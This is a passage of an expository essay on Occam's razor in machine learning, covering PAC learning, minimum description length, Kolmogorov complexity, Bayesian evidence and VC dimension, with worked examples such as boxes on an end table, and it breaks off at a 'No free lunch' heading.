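# Occam's razor in statistical learning, and whether deep networks can succeed where no simple theory exists

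## The question and the ideas it rests on

Occam's razor is the policy of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. It is named after William of Ockham, who proposed it around 1300. Tom Mitchell (2026) illustrates it with swans in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*. If every swan seen so far has been white, the simplest hypothesis is that all swans are white. Statistical learning is the study of how a machine can turn examples into predictions about new cases, and for decades its theorists used mathematical arguments to recommend some form of the razor. Deep neural networks, which underlie today's language systems, appear to violate it. They contain enormous numbers of adjustable quantities, yet they predict well even in subjects such as everyday language, where nobody has written down a short set of rules that predicts as well. Researchers still dispute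 whether this means that good prediction doesn't require simplicity, or that the networks are simple in some way that their size hides.

Every learner needs some policy of this kind. In Mitchell's retelling, David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can generalise from examples without an additional assumption, and that even "the future will be like the past" is a guess. Occam's razor is one candidate for that assumption.

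### One right answer, and Valiant's change of goal

In the 1970s and early 1980s, much of machine learning grew out of symbolic artificial intelligence, in which a program stores knowledge as logical statements and reasons by deduction. Researchers in that tradition believed that each learning problem had one correct answer, a particular logical expression, and that a good program would recover it. Thomas Dietterich, who entered the field in those years as a student of Richard Michalski, described this belief in a March 2026 interview with Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history. Michalski's programs often returned a different expression from the one the researchers had in mind. It was just as accurate on the training data and tended to work pretty well, but it was not "the right answer". The researchers had no settled practice of holding back data for testing.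 Most of them worked on toy problems because they had to know the answer in advance to grade the program.

Ross Quinlan's work on chess endings had the same aim. Dietterich and Mitchell both remember his talk about it as the best at the field's first workshop in 1980. Quinlan wrote a program, ID3, that built a decision tree (a branching series of questions about a position) to predict wins in the ending of king and rook against king and knight. The first version got about 95 percent of positions right, and he raised that to 100 the next year. Dietterich now calls this lossless compression of a giant table rather than learning.

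Leslie Valiant changed the goal. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) he asked only that a learning procedure output, with high likelihood, an expression that closely approximates the target. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the modern form. There is a set of possible cases, an unknown probability distribution D from which cases arrive, and an unknown target function f that gives each case the label 0 or 1. The learner sees cases drawn independently from D, each with its label, and returns a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability of a wrong label on a fresh case from the same source:

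error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

The learner succeeds if, for any ε and δ above zero, error(h) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows some error, ε, because finding an exactly correct rule might require seeing every rare case. It also allows some probability of failure, δ, because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the learner must return a rule that errs on at most one new case in twenty, in at least nine attempts out of ten.

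Valiant's paper uses an urn of marbles to show how much easier the weaker goal is. Suppose the marbles come in S types, some perhaps very rare, and someone tries to learn the types by drawing at random. Finding every type could take any number of draws, since one type might make up only a billionth of the urn. But 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to find types that cover all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles, with a chance of failure below 1/h, whatever the frequencies. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws.

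Dietterich told Mitchell that he found Valiant's ideas puzzling when he first heard them in a talk, and that he now dates statistical machine learning from the 1984 paper, which let researchers stop requiring the one right answer. He was most struck by how little data was needed, and added that "now we seem to be using exponential amounts of data". He was using "exponential" loosely, since Valiant's theory measures the need for data against the number of attributes and the size of the target expression, and Dietterich offered no such count for language models. But the amount of data has grown greatly. Geoffrey Hinton recalls in Mitchell's lecture that he had 104 training examples and 8 test examples for a small network of the mid-1980s that predicted the last term of statements about family trees. He compares these with the "trillion examples" of its successors.

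Valiant no longer required a learner to find the exact rule, but he still assumed that a fairly short rule existed. His learner starts with the information that the target belongs to some class of compact logical expressions, and his closing remarks describe a learnable concept as "a short program that distinguishes some natural inputs from some others". Servedio explains that researchers kept this assumption because a learner with limited computing time can succeed only if the target is "not too complex".

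### The basic terms, with ten boxes

A small example, adapted from *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986), illustrates the definitions. The task is to learn which boxes can be safely stacked on a certain end table. Someone has tried ten boxes and recorded the results. The learner gets the first six results, and the other four stay hidden until it has finished learning.

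| Box | Colour | Volume | Density | Safe? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1 | 0.1 | yes | training |
| B | red | 4 | 0.5 | yes | training |
| C | red | 3 | 1 | yes | training |
| D | blue | 6 | 1 | no | training |
| E | blue | 4 | 2 | no | training |
| F | blue | 10 | 0.9 | no | training |
| G | red | 10 | 1 | no | test |
| H | blue | 2 | 1 | yes | test |
| I | red | 2 | 2 | yes | test |
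| J | blue | 5 | 2 | no | test |

Here are three rules for deciding whether a box is safe. The first is that a box is safe if it is red. The second is that a box is safe if its weight (volume times density) is less than 5. The third is a list: A, B and C are safe, and nothing else is. *Training error* is the share of training examples that a rule gets wrong, and it is zero for all three rules. *Test error* is the share a rule gets wrong among examples held back from training. It is zero for the weight rule and one half for the other two: the colour rule fails on G and H, and the list fails on H and I. *Generalisation* means accurate prediction on cases not seen in training, and test error is the usual estimate of it. The list is a case of *memorisation* because it stores particular examples in place of a rule that covers them.

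A *model class* is the set of all functions that a learning method can return. One example is the set of all rules of the form "safe if volume times density is less than t". The number t is a *parameter*, a quantity that training adjusts, and any t between 3 and 6 fits the six training boxes. A learner that chose 3.5 would wrongly reject box I, which weighs 4, but it would still be approximately correct in Valiant's sense if few boxes in the world weigh between 3.5 and 5.

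A neural network with a thousand adjustable weights could replace that class. It passes volume, density and colour through layers of weighted sums, and it is *overparameterised*, meaning that it has more parameters than training examples. A network of that size can usually reproduce the colour rule, the weight rule or the list on these six boxes, along with countless patchwork rules that nobody would think to write down. All of them fit the training data, so the data cannot be used to choose among them.

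Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of *inductive bias* as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. They widen the term to cover anything that influences the choice, and divide it into representational bias (what the learner can express) and procedural bias (how it searches). Mitchell's narrower sense is the useful one here. A designer who leaves colour out of the records has supplied a bias, in this case a good one. A *simplicity bias* is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure.

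### What a domain theory is

The weight rule could also have come from prior knowledge instead of the data. Mitchell and colleagues gave their program a *domain theory*, a set of rules and facts that explain why an example belongs to the concept. For the boxes, it includes that weight is volume times density, that one object is lighter than another if it weighs less, and that an end table weighs 5 by default. Under a separate definition of the concept, it is safe to put a lighter object on a heavier one. Given box A alone, the program first proves that A is safe. It then checks which features the proof used, and finds that it used volume, density and the fact that the lower object is an end table, but not colour. Finally, it works back through the proof to find how far the numbers could vary without breaking a step, and arrives at the general rule that any box with volume times density below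 5 is safe on an end table. The program needs only one example, and its rule comes with a justification that comparing any number of red and blue boxes would not provide.

Explanation-based generalization requires somebody to already have a complete domain theory. *Augmenting Domain Theory for Explanation-Based Generalization* starts from this shortcoming. A complete theory is easy to provide for stacking boxes, but not for recognising a face or choosing the next word of a sentence.

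The term "domain theory" is now used beyond that method for any explicit account of how a subject works, such as Newton's laws for orbits or a grammar for a language. In *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), Valiant makes a similar distinction between "theoryful" and "theoryless" knowledge. Someone predicting an orbit can use Newton's laws as a model that covers every case, but people have no equation for choosing an investment or a life partner, and most get by anyway. He adds that the distinction depends on who is making the decision, so the mechanics of water is theoryful for a physicist but theoryless for a fish.

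A *simple domain* is one where a short rule predicts well, and a *complex domain* is one where every accurate predictor needs a lot of detail. A domain can be simple before anyone knows the rule, as orbits were before Newton. So when a network succeeds where no human has a theory, the domain may be complex, or it may have a short rule that nobody has found yet.

### Three claims that come apart

People arguing about Occam's razor in machine learning often conflate a claim about the world (this domain is simple), advice (a learner should prefer simple models) and a description of a trained network (it computes a simple function). Each can hold even when another does not.

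A domain can have a tiny program while a network trained on it contains no such program. Dietterich's example, in the interview with Mitchell, is chess. He said that language models could state the rules and judge whether a move was legal, but began to make illegal moves when asked to play, although a very small program can follow the rules perfectly. He thought the models looked like kernel methods, which predict a new case by smoothing between similar training cases, and he called the field's condition a crisis. His description of what models can do will become outdated, and he granted that they could be trained to play properly, but the logical point does not depend on it. A short rule may even be infeasible for any learner to find. Valiant noted in 1984 that a good cipher is easy to compute for anyone who holds the key, but that no feasible procedure can work out even an approximation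 to it from examples.

The advice can also be sound where the world is complex. Suppose safe stacking really depends on forty details of shape, surface and balance, but weight alone is enough to judge nine boxes in ten correctly. Six records are too few to show how all forty details matter. A learner that tries to fit them all will mostly fit coincidences in those six boxes, and one that uses only weight will probably predict better, even though its rule is false. With six million records, the learner that fits all the details might well predict better.

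Following Occam's razor can also produce a network that is simple but wrong. "Safe if red" is shorter than "safe if volume times density is less than 5", and it fits the training boxes perfectly. A learner that always took the shortest fitting rule would therefore choose colour and get half the test boxes wrong. The trained network would be useless even though both it and the domain are simple.

Whether Occam's razor holds also depends on how simplicity is measured. Boosting is a method that builds a long series of models, often small decision trees, and combines their votes. Dietterich recalls that Leo Breiman's experiments showed accuracy on new data still improving after the combined model fitted the training data perfectly. Quinlan was outraged, since the voting trees amount to one gigantic tree with many leaves that no data support. Preferring the simpler model was a mistake here if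 simplicity means few trees, but perhaps not if it means something like the smoothness of the combined vote. Dietterich suspects that nobody has fully answered Quinlan yet.

### The four positions

The classical position is that a learner should prefer simple models, for reasons drawn from coding theory, Bayesian inference and the limited capacity of small model classes. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues contributed to this position by connecting Occam's razor with Valiant's model of learning. Vladimir Vapnik and others reply that many real domains have no simple rule, so a learner should aim to predict accurately without first finding one. Other researchers hold that deep networks are consistent with the razor, because they tend to learn simple functions among the many that fit the data. Sceptics doubt that "simplicity" explains anything until someone shows why it suits the data.

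## The argument from short descriptions

The coding argument for simple models starts from the fact that any regularity in data can be used to write the data down in less space. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives three strings of 10,000 binary digits as examples. A string that repeats 0001 can be compressed to a one-line program. A string of fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed by any useful amount. A string that looks random but has four times as many 0s as 1s can be compressed to a little under three-quarters of its original length. Researchers in this tradition equate learning with finding regularities, so they measure how much a learner has learned by how much it can compress its data.

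### Why a probability model is a code

A code gives each possible message its own string of binary digits, called a codeword. The argument uses *prefix codes*, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each message ends. For three messages a, b and c, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code.

Short codewords are scarce. Giving 0 to message a uses up every string that begins with 0, which is half of all strings. The codewords 10 and 11 use up a quarter each, and then nothing is left. In general a codeword of L bits uses up a share 2^(−L) of the available strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1:

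Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, summed over all messages x.

This is the Kraft inequality. Positive numbers that total at most 1 can serve as probabilities, so every prefix code corresponds to a probability distribution. The correspondence also runs the other way. For any distribution p there is a prefix code with lengths

L(x) = −log₂ p(x),

rounded up to a whole bit. A message with probability 1/8 gets 3 bits. If the messages really do arrive with probabilities p, no other code has a shorter average length. In the lopsided string above, where a fifth of the digits are 1s, each 1 costs 2.32 bits and each 0 costs 0.32, for an average of 0.72.

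Code length therefore also works as a score for predictions, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 scores 0.15 bits if it rains and 3.3 bits if it doesn't. Any method that forecasts a long weather record well, one day at a time, can be used to compress it well, and vice versa.

Because short codewords are scarce, it also follows that no code can compress most data. Grünwald calculates that a code fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits on a string of fair coin tosses. If such a code shortens some data by hundreds of bits, coincidence is a very poor explanation. The code must be fixed in advance because anyone who has seen the data can invent a code that gives that dataset the codeword 1.

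### Minimum description length

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, turned this into a rule for choosing models: take the one that gives the shortest description of the observed data, and count the bits it takes to describe the model itself. For a hypothesis H and data D, the learner minimises

L(H) + L(D | H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H. L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D to someone who already has H, and it equals −log₂ p(D | H) when H assigns probabilities. Wallace and Boulton had made a similar proposal in 1968, as Roos notes in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, but theirs was explicitly Bayesian.

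Here is a small case. Someone measures a quantity y at x = 0, 1, 2, …, 9 and records whole numbers between 0 and 1,023:

50, 141, 230, 319, 410, 501, 590, 681, 769, 860.

Sending the ten values directly takes 10 bits each, or 100 bits in all. The line y = 50 + 90x comes within 1 of every value, with errors of 0, +1, 0, −1, 0, +1, 0, +1, −1 and 0. Its two coefficients take 10 bits each. With the codeword 0 for no error, 10 for +1 and 11 for −1, the errors take 15 bits, so the coefficients and errors together take 35 bits.

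| Description | Bits for the curve | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the values as they stand | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| straight line | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| parabola | 30 | at least 10 | at least 40 |
| polynomial of degree nine | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A parabola cannot shorten the description further, since its third coefficient takes 10 bits and could save at most 5. A polynomial of degree nine passes exactly through all ten points, but there is such a polynomial for each of the 2^100 tables that the observer might have recorded. A code that treats those polynomials alike needs 100 bits to pick one out, which is as many as it takes to record the table itself. The polynomial's predictions are correspondingly bad. At x = 10 the line gives 950, while the polynomial gives 1,257, because it fits errors of one unit as if they were part of the pattern and magnifies them.

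With more data, coefficients deserve more digits, though not many more. A set of n noisy measurements usually pins down a coefficient only to within about 1/√n, so any further digits would describe noise. Rissanen showed that the best two-part code for a model with k parameters has a length of about

−log₂ p(D | best fit) + (k/2) log₂ n,

plus a term that doesn't grow with n. Each parameter costs 3.3 bits when n is 100 and 10 bits when n is a million. The saving from a parameter that captures a real bend in the data grows much faster, in proportion to n. A learner that minimises description length will therefore fit straight lines to small samples and add bends as the data accumulate.

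Grünwald uses this to answer a question from Geoffrey Webb, a critic of the razor: "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Suppose the true curve is an exponential, which no polynomial matches exactly, and the learner can choose only polynomials. As the sample grows, the learner will select polynomials of higher and higher degree, and its curve will converge on the exponential. So the principle is a strategy for limited data, like the advice to judge boxes by weight alone when records are few. It doesn't assume that simple models are more likely to be true. This limits what the principle implies about large networks, because with trillions of examples, the model with the shortest total description could be enormous.

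### A guarantee for short rules

Blumer and colleagues, in *Occam's razor* (1987), connected minimum description length, which concerns the data in hand, to generalisation, which concerns new cases. They proved that any fast procedure for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is a successful learner in Valiant's sense. In the version that Kearns and Vazirani give in *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their textbook on learning theory, "nearly shortest" allows the hypothesis to grow with the number of examples m, as long as it grows no faster than m^β for some β below 1. For large samples it is then much shorter than the list of m labels that it reproduces. A lookup table doesn't qualify, because with n yes-or-no attributes it uses n + 1 bits per example to store a one-bit label.

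A later form of the result also covers rules that make some errors in training. Its proof takes three steps. First, suppose someone picks a single rule h before seeing any data. Its training error is then an average over m independent cases, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average is misleadingly low:

Pr[true error(h) > training error(h) + ε] ≤ e^(−2mε²).

With 10,000 examples, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than 0.02 is at most about 1 in 3,000.

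A real learner sees the data first, then searches through many rules and returns one that fits, so it may well return one that fits only by luck. The second step therefore uses the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If the probabilities of being misled by each rule add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ no rule in the class is misleading.

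The third step keeps that sum finite when there are infinitely many rules. Write every rule in a prefix code, let |h| be the length of rule h in bits, and allow h a failure probability of δ · 2^(−|h|). By the Kraft inequality these allowances total at most δ. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to the allowance and solving for ε gives the *Occam bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

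true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √( (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

The square root is a ceiling on the generalisation gap. These are its values for 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05:

| Length of the rule in bits | Ceiling on the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.9 |

With 10,000 training examples, a 100-bit rule that fits them all will err on at most 6 percent of new cases. For a 10,000-bit rule, which has one bit for every training label, this ceiling is higher than the error rate of a coin toss. For a million-bit rule, the ceiling is above 100 percent, so it rules nothing out. The million-bit rule might still predict perfectly, but its training error no longer proves that it will predict well. Lowering the ceiling to 10 percent requires about 35 training examples per bit, or 35 million for the million-bit rule.

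For a rule with no training errors, a sharper calculation replaces the square root with (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. This lowers the bound for a 1,000-bit rule from 0.19 to 0.07, but the bounds for the longer rules are still too high to be useful.

These figures show why large networks looked unpromising. A network with a million weights, at 16 bits each, takes 16 million bits to write out in full, and the bound is useless unless someone finds a much shorter code. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that even the number of digits kept for each weight affects the result. They avoid choosing this number by using a prequential code, which encodes each batch of labels using the predictions of a network trained on the earlier batches, so nobody has to transmit the weights.

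### What the proof actually uses

The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the theorem but denies that it vindicates Occam's razor. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), he argues that the proof works because short rules are few, not because they are simple. To show this, he numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of data points. With 1,000 data points, this leaves only 168 rules, nearly all of them extremely long programs. The chance that any rule on the list with a true error of 1 percent or more fits all 1,000 points is below 168 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.7 percent. A learner restricted to this list therefore gets a strong guarantee of low error whenever one of its rules fits the data.

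These rules do have short descriptions in a code designed for the list, since eight bits are enough to pick out one of 168. But a defender who relies on such a code concedes the main point, because "short" in the Occam bound means short in whatever code someone fixed beforehand, and that code can favour any rules at all. The guarantee is stronger when a learner commits early to a small number of candidates. The theorem gives no reason to expect that the candidates people call simple will be the ones that fit, and if none of them fits, the guarantee is useless.

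### Bayesian evidence

David MacKay arrived at the razor through Bayesian inference, in which probabilities express degrees of belief. MacKay, in *Bayesian interpolation* (1992), compared models by their *evidence*, which is the probability that a model M gives to the observed data when averaged over every setting of its parameters w, each weighted by how credible it was beforehand:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | w, M) P(w | M) dw.

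The probabilities that a model gives to all possible datasets must add up to 1, so a flexible model, which can fit many datasets, spreads its probability thinly over them. A rigid model concentrates its probability on a few. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, draws the two as curves over the possible datasets, one low and wide and the other tall and narrow. If the observed data fall under the tall curve, the rigid model gives them a higher probability than the flexible one does, so they are evidence for the rigid model.

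Ten coin tosses can show the effect. One model assumes the coin is fair, so it gives every sequence of ten results a probability of 1/1,024. The other has an adjustable bias, with every value between 0 and 1 equally credible at the start. If the tosses produce five heads, the adjustable model gives that sequence a probability of 1/2,772, so the evidence favours the fair coin by 2.7 to 1. With nine heads, the adjustable model gives the sequence a probability of 1/110, and the evidence favours the adjustable model by more than 9 to 1.

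In the case of five heads, the best setting of the bias is one half, so the adjustable model can fit the data as well as the fair-coin model. The comparison still favors the fair-coin model because the adjustable model also assigned probability to lopsided sequences that didn't occur. This result requires no prior preference for the fair coin, which is what MacKay meant by writing that Bayesian comparison "automatically" embodies the razor.

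Taking −log₂ of a model's evidence converts it to a code length in bits. The fair-coin model encodes the sequence with five heads in 10 bits, and the adjustable model encodes it in 11.4. In 1978, the year of Rissanen's paper, Gideon Schwarz derived the same penalty, (k/2) log₂ n, from a Bayesian comparison of models with large samples.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how widely a model spreads its probability. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two laws that relate the strength of a stimulus, such as a light, to how strong it seems. Fechner's law is y = a ln(x + b) and Stevens's is y = ax^b, so each has two parameters. The experimenters generated many noisy samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to every sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67 percent of the trials, although Fechner's had produced all the data.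 Stevens's law is more flexible, even though it has the same number of parameters.

Conversely, a model with a vast number of parameters receives only a small penalty if its prior puts most of the probability on a narrow range of functions. So the Bayesian penalty depends on the prior, P(w | M), rather than on the network's size. If the adjustable model's prior had been concentrated near one half, the model would have done about as well as the fair coin after five heads.

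### The shortest program

Each code so far suits one kind of data, such as points near a curve or tosses of a coin. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed using a general-purpose programming language as the code. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. The first million digits of π look random, but a short program can calculate them, so their complexity is low.

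No program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. Trying all programs from the shortest upwards doesn't help, because some run forever and no general test can identify which.

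Solomonoff built a method of prediction on this idea. In his method, a computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. Any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so a short program is far more likely than a long one. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. To predict the digit after x, the method compares the prior probabilities of x followed by 1 and x followed by 0.

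Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why this has seemed like an ideal. Solomonoff's prior is a weighted mixture of every computable way of assigning probabilities to strings. If a component has weight w, the mixture gives every string at least w times the probability that the component gives it. The mixture's total loss, measured in code length, therefore exceeds that component's by at most −log₂ w bits on any sequence, however long. For a predictor with weight 2^(−100), the excess is at most 100 bits. For one with weight 2^(−1,000,000), perhaps because it contains a huge grammar, it is at most a million bits, which is a lot for a short text but negligible for a library. So this ideal learner would cope with complex domains too, given enough data.

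The obstacle is that no computable method can succeed on every computable sequence. Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at every step, a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, so some program predicts it perfectly, but the original predictor never does better than guessing. Solomonoff's method avoids this limit only because it is not computable. Programs can approximate its predictions, but nobody can tell how close an approximation is, and Sterkenburg notes that every computable approximation loses the universal guarantee that made the method attractive.

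He also doubts that the guarantee has much to do with simplicity, because it holds as long as every component has some positive weight. Favouring short programs is only one way to arrange this. Any scheme must give tiny weights to all programs beyond some length, since infinitely many positive weights with a finite total must eventually become small. But this is another form of the scarcity that Shalizi pointed to, and it doesn't settle which programs should have the large weights. With realistic amounts of data, that choice determines the predictions.

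### Short in which language?

In the example of the ten boxes, the colour rule was shorter than the weight rule only because both were written in English. The weight rule would be shorter in a language that had a single word for things lighter than an end table but could define red only by wavelengths of light. A learner that always chose the shortest rule that fit would therefore change its answer if its vocabulary changed, even if the boxes stayed the same.

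The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*. Given two general-purpose languages A and B, someone can write an interpreter in A that runs any program written in B. If the interpreter takes c bits, then for every string x

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where K_A and K_B are the Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages. The same holds with A and B exchanged, for some other constant. The constants do not depend on x, so as x gets longer the difference per digit shrinks to nothing. On this view the choice of language is a detail that enough data will wash out.

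But the constant c can be large compared with the available data. Suppose it is 10,000 bits, which is small for an interpreter. A rule that takes 100 bits in one language might then take 10,100 in another. With 10,000 training examples, the ceiling in the Occam bound would rise from 0.06 to 0.59, making a strong guarantee useless even though the rule and the data are the same. Solomonoff's prior is just as sensitive to the choice of language, since every ten extra bits divide a program's probability by about a thousand.

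Sterkenburg adds that the theorem depends on whether the languages or the data are chosen first. If someone fixes two languages and then lets the data grow, the two complexities per digit converge. If the dataset comes first, the difference between its complexities in two languages chosen afterwards can be any size, because one language might have a one-letter command that prints exactly that dataset. A researcher with a particular finite dataset is in this second case. Convergence of complexity per digit also doesn't ensure that two versions of Solomonoff's method, built on different languages, will make the same predictions on every sequence.

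Rissanen and his successors dealt with the problem by restricting the codes. In what Grünwald calls refined minimum description length, the statistician encodes the data with a single code for the whole model class, chosen to minimize the worst-case excess length over the best-fitting member of the class. Rewriting the parameters in different units or combinations does not change the code. Grünwald maintains that nothing arbitrary is left for a finite list of well-behaved models, and the method works as intended for Fechner's and Stevens's laws. He grants that some choice returns when the list is infinite, and someone still has to draw up the list. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends two-part codes to transformers, the networks behind current language models, and proves that codes exist that are optimal up to an additive constant. That constant again leaves room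 for choice, since the designer's prior over the weights determines which networks count as simple.

The Occam bound is valid in any language fixed before seeing the data, but it is useful only if the rules that hold in the domain are short in that language. Physicists' notation makes the laws of motion short because physicists developed it to describe motion. A language that does the same for images or English would already contain a lot of knowledge about them. Sterkenburg therefore treats an argument for a preferred language as an argument for a particular inductive bias, and holds that, like any other such argument, it needs an account of which data the bias suits.

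## The argument from limited model classes, and what it assumes about the world

The Occam bound gives every rule a codeword, so the bound depends on the choice of code. It also can't cover all the straight lines that might divide a page in two, because there are more lines than finite codewords. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided both problems by counting the different ways a model class can label a given set of points. Two lines that leave the same points on the same sides count once, no matter how their equations are written.

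### Three points and four

There are eight ways to label three points on a page 0 or 1. If the points are not in a row, for each labelling some straight line has all the 1s on one side and all the 0s on the other. A model class *shatters* a set of points if it can reproduce every labelling of the set, as straight lines do here.

Straight lines can't shatter any set of four points. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate the ends of one diagonal, labelled 1, from the ends of the other, labelled 0. Such a line would have one whole diagonal on each side, which is impossible because the diagonals cross. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate that point, labelled 0, from the corners, labelled 1, because any line with all three corners on one side has the whole triangle on that side. If three of the points lie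 in a row, no line can separate the middle one from both its neighbours.

The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set that it shatters. Straight lines have a VC dimension of 3, even though they can't shatter three points in a row, because the class only has to shatter one set of that size. The weight rules for stacking boxes have a VC dimension of 1, because a threshold can make any single box safe or unsafe, but no threshold makes the heavier of two boxes safe and the lighter one unsafe. *Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) notes that the VC dimension of linear models equals the number of parameters. A polynomial becomes a linear model if its powers count as extra inputs, so quadratic curves on the page, which have six coefficients, have a VC dimension of 6.

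As the number of points grows beyond a class's VC dimension, the fraction of possible labellings the class can produce shrinks quickly. Straight lines can label m points in at most m² − m + 2 ways. That is 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten, and 9,902 of the more than 10^30 labellings of a hundred. In general, a class with VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways when m is at least d, where e is about 2.718.

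### From labellings to a guarantee

The proof of the Occam bound adds up the chances that each rule is misleading, which doesn't work directly for infinitely many lines. Vapnik and Chervonenkis imagined drawing a second sample of m cases. If a function's true error is far above its training error, it will probably make more errors on the second sample than on the first. Whether it does depends only on how it labels the 2m points, and the class has at most (2em/d)^d ways of labelling those. The union bound then has a finite number of terms again. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

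|true error − training error| ≤ √( (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) / m ).

This property, *uniform convergence*, means that with enough examples, the training errors of all the functions in the class are close to their true errors at the same time. A learner can therefore search the whole class for the function with the lowest training error, and with probability at least 1 − δ, that function's true error will exceed its training error by no more than the bound. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.06 for straight lines, 0.25 for a class with VC dimension 100, and 0.63 for VC dimension 1,000. For VC dimension 5,000, the bound is above 1 and therefore useless, which is why the success of large networks was surprising.

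A finite VC dimension is also necessary. If a class shatters sets of every size, then for any number of examples m, all the data could come from a shattered set of 2m points. After m examples the learner has seen at most half of the points, and the class still contains a function for every possible labelling of the rest. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) gives the number of examples needed for an error within ε of the best in the class as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to constant factors. This is the requirement for the least favourable source of data, and the paper cites experiments from 1992 in which far fewer examples were enough.

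### Underfitting, overfitting and a penalty for capacity

A small class can still be a bad choice, because it may contain no accurate function. The true error of whatever the learner returns has two parts:

true error = error of the best function in the class + extra error from not finding it.

A learner *underfits* when the first part is large, for example because it fits a straight line to data that follow a circle. It *overfits* when the second part is large because it has chosen a function that matches chance patterns in the sample. Enlarging the class usually lowers the first part and raises the second.

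Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed *structural risk minimisation* as a way to balance the two. Before seeing the data, someone arranges a series of classes in order of increasing capacity. The learner then picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty. The penalty is the bound above for the function's class, with the allowed chance of failure δ shared out among the classes. Suppose there are five classes, and the best function in each has the training error shown here:

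| VC dimension | Training error | Penalty, 10,000 examples | Sum | Penalty, 100,000 examples | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

With 10,000 examples, the learner chooses a function from the class with VC dimension 10, and with 100,000, from the class with VC dimension 30. A learner that looked only at training error would choose the largest class both times. The sums in the table are upper bounds on the true error, so the larger classes might have errors far below their bounds, but the learner would have no guarantee of this.

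### Capacity belongs to the class

VC dimension does not always track how complex a class is. For polynomials it rises with the number of coefficients, but a class with a single parameter can have infinite VC dimension. One example is the class of functions sin(αx), where each function labels a point 1 if the sine is positive and 0 if it is negative. Setting α to 101π labels the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as 1, 0 and 1, because the sines of 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π are positive, negative and positive. The same method works for any number of points in the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, because each further digit of α/π can store one more label, which lets the single parameter serve as a lookup table.

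Pedro Domingos used the sine curves in 1999 to argue that VC dimension does not measure simplicity. Vapnik had drawn a stronger conclusion in 1998. He took Occam's razor to recommend the fewest parameters, found no support for this in the theory, and concluded that the principle is "misleading and perhaps should be discarded". Sterkenburg replies that a class able to fit almost anything can reasonably be called complex. He adds that VC dimension has an advantage over description length as a measure of complexity, because it does not change when the functions are rewritten in another language.

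VC dimension still describes the whole class, not any individual function in it. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d functions, so a class of 1,000 functions has a VC dimension of at most 9, even if each function is a program a million lines long. Shalizi made the same point with his list of very long programs, but Judea Pearl had made it by 1978, before Valiant's paper and the Occam theorem. Pearl derived a guarantee for short sentences in a formal language, and wrote that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis". The point also matters for deep learning, where Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that no such theorem supports newer claims about the simplicity of individual networks.

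### No free lunch

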